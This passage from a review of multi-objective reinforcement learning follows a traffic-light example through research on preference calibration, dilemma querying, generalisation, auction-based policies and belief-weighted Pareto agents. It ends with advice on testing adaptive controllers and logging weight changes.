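The researchers tested this on a simulated arm that carried a block of varying weight, a cup of varying fullness or a utensil of varying sharpness. Simulated users answered 100 first-stage questions when the situation affected one feature, and 300 when it affected all three. Rival methods got the same number of questions, all about overall preferences. With 5 to 10 second-stage questions, the rewards learned from calibrated features were up to 15% more accurate at ranking pairs of situations. Learning from calibrated features matched the rivals' accuracy with about a tenth as many second-stage questions.

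These conditions suited the method because the simulated users' preferences were weighted sums of calibrated features, which is the form it fits. In the tests with one affected feature, it was also given the identity of that feature. Its lead shrank when the situation affected all three features. It also sometimes failed to learn that a feature had stopped mattering, for instance when the stove was off, because randomly chosen questions covered too few of those situations.

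Twelve people then taught the method their own preferences about two features, with 100 questions for each. They rated every calibrated version above the raw feature, and the ratings levelled off after about 50 questions. They judged the results on a screen, so the study doesn't show how a robot would behave after this training. Only six of the twelve broadly agreed on how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person, and seven agreed on how heat should affect distance from the stove.

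At the crossing, pedestrians could use the first kind of question to explain how rain or darkness changes how bad a wait is, and drivers could do the same for a delay. That would improve each group's reward function. In the second kind of question, one person trades features off, so the answers can't settle how much weight drivers should get relative to pedestrians.

### Asking only about the hard cases

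In another approach, the agent makes easy decisions itself and asks a person about the others. *Learning to identify and settle dilemmas through contextual user preferences* (Chaput, Matignon and Guillermin, 2023) presents such a system. The system first learns a range of actions by training with several weightings. For each action, it divides the expected return on each objective by what the return would be if every reward were as high as possible. The user sets minimum levels for these ratios and can allow alternatives, such as 60% on both ecology and well-being, or 80% on ecology and 50% on well-being. The agent acts by itself if at least one action meets the minimum levels; otherwise, the situation is a *dilemma*.

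The user settles a new dilemma by choosing an action and defining a context, meaning an upper and lower bound on each thing the agent observes. The agent repeats that action whenever a later dilemma falls within those bounds.

Suppose the highest possible returns at the crossing are 10 for drivers and 9 for pedestrians, and the town wants each group to get at least 50% of its maximum. By day, the balanced policy meets both targets, with 60% for drivers and 56% for pedestrians. At night, even the walkers-first policy gives pedestrians only 25%. The controller would then prompt the town for a decision, and the town could define "night" as a context and choose the cars-first policy for it. The town would have made that choice openly, whereas with fixed weights the switch would have happened automatically because pedestrian returns fell.

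Chaput and colleagues tested the system on simulated buildings that share an energy grid, with well-being, affordability, equity and environmental sustainability as the objectives. The user had to define 42 contexts over 10,000 time steps, most of them near the start. The system discarded dominated and near-identical actions, which cut the choice from 45 actions to an average of four. But the user was one of the researchers, who knew how the system worked. The small number of contexts could also mean that they were too broad, and the researchers didn't check whether the user would have made the same choice in each later dilemma. The agents had also learned a limited range of actions. In a separate test with 20 random weightings, every policy scored only about 0.2 out of 1 on the environmental objective.

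With several stakeholders, the town also has to decide who answers, because a driver and a pedestrian might agree that a situation is a dilemma but resolve it in opposite ways.

### Environments the agent hasn't seen

Agents often learn behavior that works only in their training environments. Teoh and colleagues tested eight multi-objective algorithms in six simulated domains, varying features such as friction and body mass. They trained each agent on randomly chosen settings, then tested it mostly at the extremes of the range. Their measure rescales each objective from 0 to 1 within each environment, then calculates the share of possible score combinations that the agent's policies can match or beat. It divides this share by the same figure for the best known policies, so 1 is a perfect score.

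The best algorithm scored 0.66 in a simple lunar-landing task. The best scores for three simulated robot bodies were 0.56, 0.41 and 0.28. In a maze with lava, the best was 0.37, and in Super Mario Bros. it was 0.07. The researchers left one Mario stage out of training. Scores on it were close to zero even though it looked like several others, which suggests that the agents had memorised their training stages.

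The measure has two weaknesses for comparing stakeholders. Rescaling within each environment hides differences in stakes, as it did at the night-time crossing. A policy that leaves one objective at the bottom of its range also adds nothing to the score. At the crossing, an agent that had learned only the balanced policy would get a perfect 1, while an agent that had learned both the cars-first and walkers-first policies would get 0. Even so, the scores are low enough to show that success in one environment is poor evidence of success in others.

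Teoh and colleagues also found that the best weights can change even when the goal stays the same. They trained an ordinary agent to make a one-legged robot hop, using a single reward based mostly on forward speed and a bonus for not falling. Several agents trained on separate objectives scored higher on that same reward in the test environments. On a normal floor, the best policy came from a high weight on speed, which made the robot lean forward. On a slippery floor, it came from more weight on torso height, which kept the robot upright. However, the researchers picked the best policy for each environment after seeing the scores, which would not be available when choosing weights for a robot on an unfamiliar floor.

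*BEAVER* (2025) provides similar tests for agents that control buildings, where the climate and the building's thermal properties alter the effect of each action. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) considers how an agent could generalise from a single training context. It assumes that the agent can observe how a small change in the context would alter its rewards and transitions, which might be possible in a traffic simulator but wouldn't be on a real street.

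### New people and new priorities

An agent can also meet stakeholders who weren't there during training. Shelton's system could drop a source of reward without retraining, and *Auction-Based Online Policy Adaptation for Evolving Objectives* (Shabadi and Mallik, 2026) also handles new ones. Each objective has its own policy, which bids for control, and the highest bidder chooses the next action. When an objective appears or disappears, the system adds or removes the matching policy. Shabadi and Mallik prove that, under mild assumptions, there are equilibria in which no policy gains by bidding dishonestly and the most urgent objective wins.

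This works immediately only for objectives of the same type, such as reaching different destinations, because the system can then run copies of one trained policy. Tram passengers who want the same thing as bus passengers could join easily, but residents who want less noise might need a new policy. Comparing bids also means comparing urgency between stakeholders, so someone has to justify the common scale.

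Priorities can also change during a task. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) describes an AI manager whose stakeholder re-ranks cost, speed and quality while the work is under way. It treats adapting without costly retraining as an open problem. Its claim that existing methods for several objectives break when weights shift during use is too strong, since Abels and colleagues' network coped with continually changing prices. However, that network received the new weights directly, and inferring them from a few corrections, as *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* suggests, is harder.

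### Losing influence through a bad forecast

Weights can also shift because stakeholders disagree about facts. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell study an agent that serves people with different beliefs about its environment. Each person judges a policy by their own forecasts. If the agent's policy is Pareto-optimal by those forecasts, the agent must give more weight over time to whoever predicted its observations better.

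For some starting weights, such a policy maximizes w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂], where Eⱼ is the average by person j's beliefs and Uⱼ is that person's utility. Each average adds up the utilities of all possible histories, multiplied by the probability that the person gave them. Once the agent has seen part of a history, person j's utility therefore counts in proportion to

wⱼ × (the probability that j gave to what the agent has observed).

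Suppose drivers and pedestrians start with weights of 0.5 each, and disagree about whether it will rain on the day the lights start working. Drivers give rain a probability of 0.9 and pedestrians 0.3. If it rains, multiplying each group's weight by the probability it gave rain yields 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for drivers and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 for pedestrians. Dividing each by their sum gives new weights of 0.75 and 0.25. A second event with the same forecasts and result would make them 0.9 and 0.1. If everyone held the same beliefs, the weights would never change, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

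Both groups have a reason to accept this in advance. Suppose rain does not affect the returns. If it rains, drivers' weight is above 7/15, so the controller runs cars-first. If it stays dry, their weight falls to 0.125 and the controller runs walkers-first. Drivers expect 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.2 under their own forecast, and pedestrians expect 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 9 = 6.9 under theirs. Both figures are higher than under the balanced policy, and no ordinary lottery gives both groups as much.

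But the groups get these high figures only because they use different probabilities for rain. In effect, they have made a bet that both expect to win. Anyone who uses a single probability for rain will calculate the same returns as for an ordinary lottery between the two policies.

A bet can even be certain to lower the total value. In Critch and Russell's example, Alice and Bob each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the whole cake goes to whoever is right, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, more than the 20 they would get by sharing. But whatever the colour, one gets 30 and the other gets nothing, for a total of 30, while sharing would give a total of 40.

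Desai, Critch and Russell built a small agent of this kind in 2018, in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. It moves around a grid with two goals. One person wants it to reach goal 1 and believes its moves always work. The other wants it to reach goal 2 and believes a fifth of its moves fail. When every move worked, the agent headed for goal 2 at first, but turned towards goal 1 after eight successes in a row. Each success multiplies the first person's relative weight by 1/0.8, so eight multiply it by about six. In a run where moves could fail, the first move failed. The first person had given failure a probability of zero, so their weight fell to zero and no later observation could restore it.

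Desai and colleagues also simulated what the losing person would expect at each step. The supporter of goal 2 remained hopeful until the agent turned, when their expected reward fell sharply. The researchers note that losing parties may be tempted to end the cooperation at such a point. The arrangement therefore needs some way to hold people to it.

Consent in advance is the best argument that the shift is fair. Two companies with good advice and similar resources might reasonably accept such a contract, since refusing it would leave both worse off by their own estimates. The argument is weaker for the public. People with less access to information would tend to lose influence, although a poor traffic forecast doesn't make a long wait or an injury any less bad for them. Children and future residents would also be bound by forecasts they never made.

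The theorem also assumes that everyone knows everyone else's beliefs and still disagrees. Critch and Russell want future work to help people share information first, which would leave them less to bet on. A town could also use observations to improve its forecasts while keeping the weights fixed. It would give up a policy that both groups prefer based on their original forecasts, but neither group would lose influence for having been wrong.

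### Testing the adaptation

An adaptive controller can fail in ways that a fixed one can't, such as by misidentifying the context. At the crossing, choosing walkers-first at night loses 2.15 points of weighted score, while choosing cars-first by day loses only 1. The controller will therefore run cars-first once it puts the probability of night above about 32%. On a dark winter afternoon, with children leaving school, it could assign a 65% probability to daytime and still give pedestrians their lowest return.

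Mistakes about the current situation matter most when different situations call for opposite actions. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026) contrasts a small change in friction with a control that suddenly works in reverse. A slightly wrong estimate of friction does little harm, but an agent that can't tell whether the control is reversed has to average contradictory behaviours and often does badly in both contexts. Developers should therefore test a controller on ambiguous situations as well as on clear examples of day and night, and report the two sets of results separately.

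The controller may also fail to detect some of the people it affects. Suppose as many people walk at night as by day, but the camera detects only a quarter of them in the dark. The controller then records the same returns as in the earlier table and runs cars-first. The pedestrians' true return is 2, when it could have been 9. More training on the camera's data wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the data look the same as they would on a quiet street. The town would need a separate count, by people or by a different kind of sensor. In an auction, no policy would bid for a group that the system doesn't recognise.

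A controller's priorities can also change without anyone's approval. In *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), several agents share fixed team weights on finishing a task and saving energy. Each agent also has its own weights, which started out the same but moved apart as training adjusted them. The method is designed this way so that each agent can contribute differently to the team, but an official who looked only at the team's weights wouldn't know what each agent was optimising.

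An agent that infers priorities from people's behaviour poses a similar risk. If pedestrians stop pressing the button because it is broken, the agent may infer that they mind waiting less. Developers can test for this by varying inputs such as button presses while keeping the council's instructions the same, and checking whether the agent's weights change. They also need to log the weights, the recorded rewards and the name of whoever approved each change. A log of the lights alone would show that cars went first at night, but not whether this was because fewer people were walking, the camera had missed them or someone had cut their weight to 0.15.
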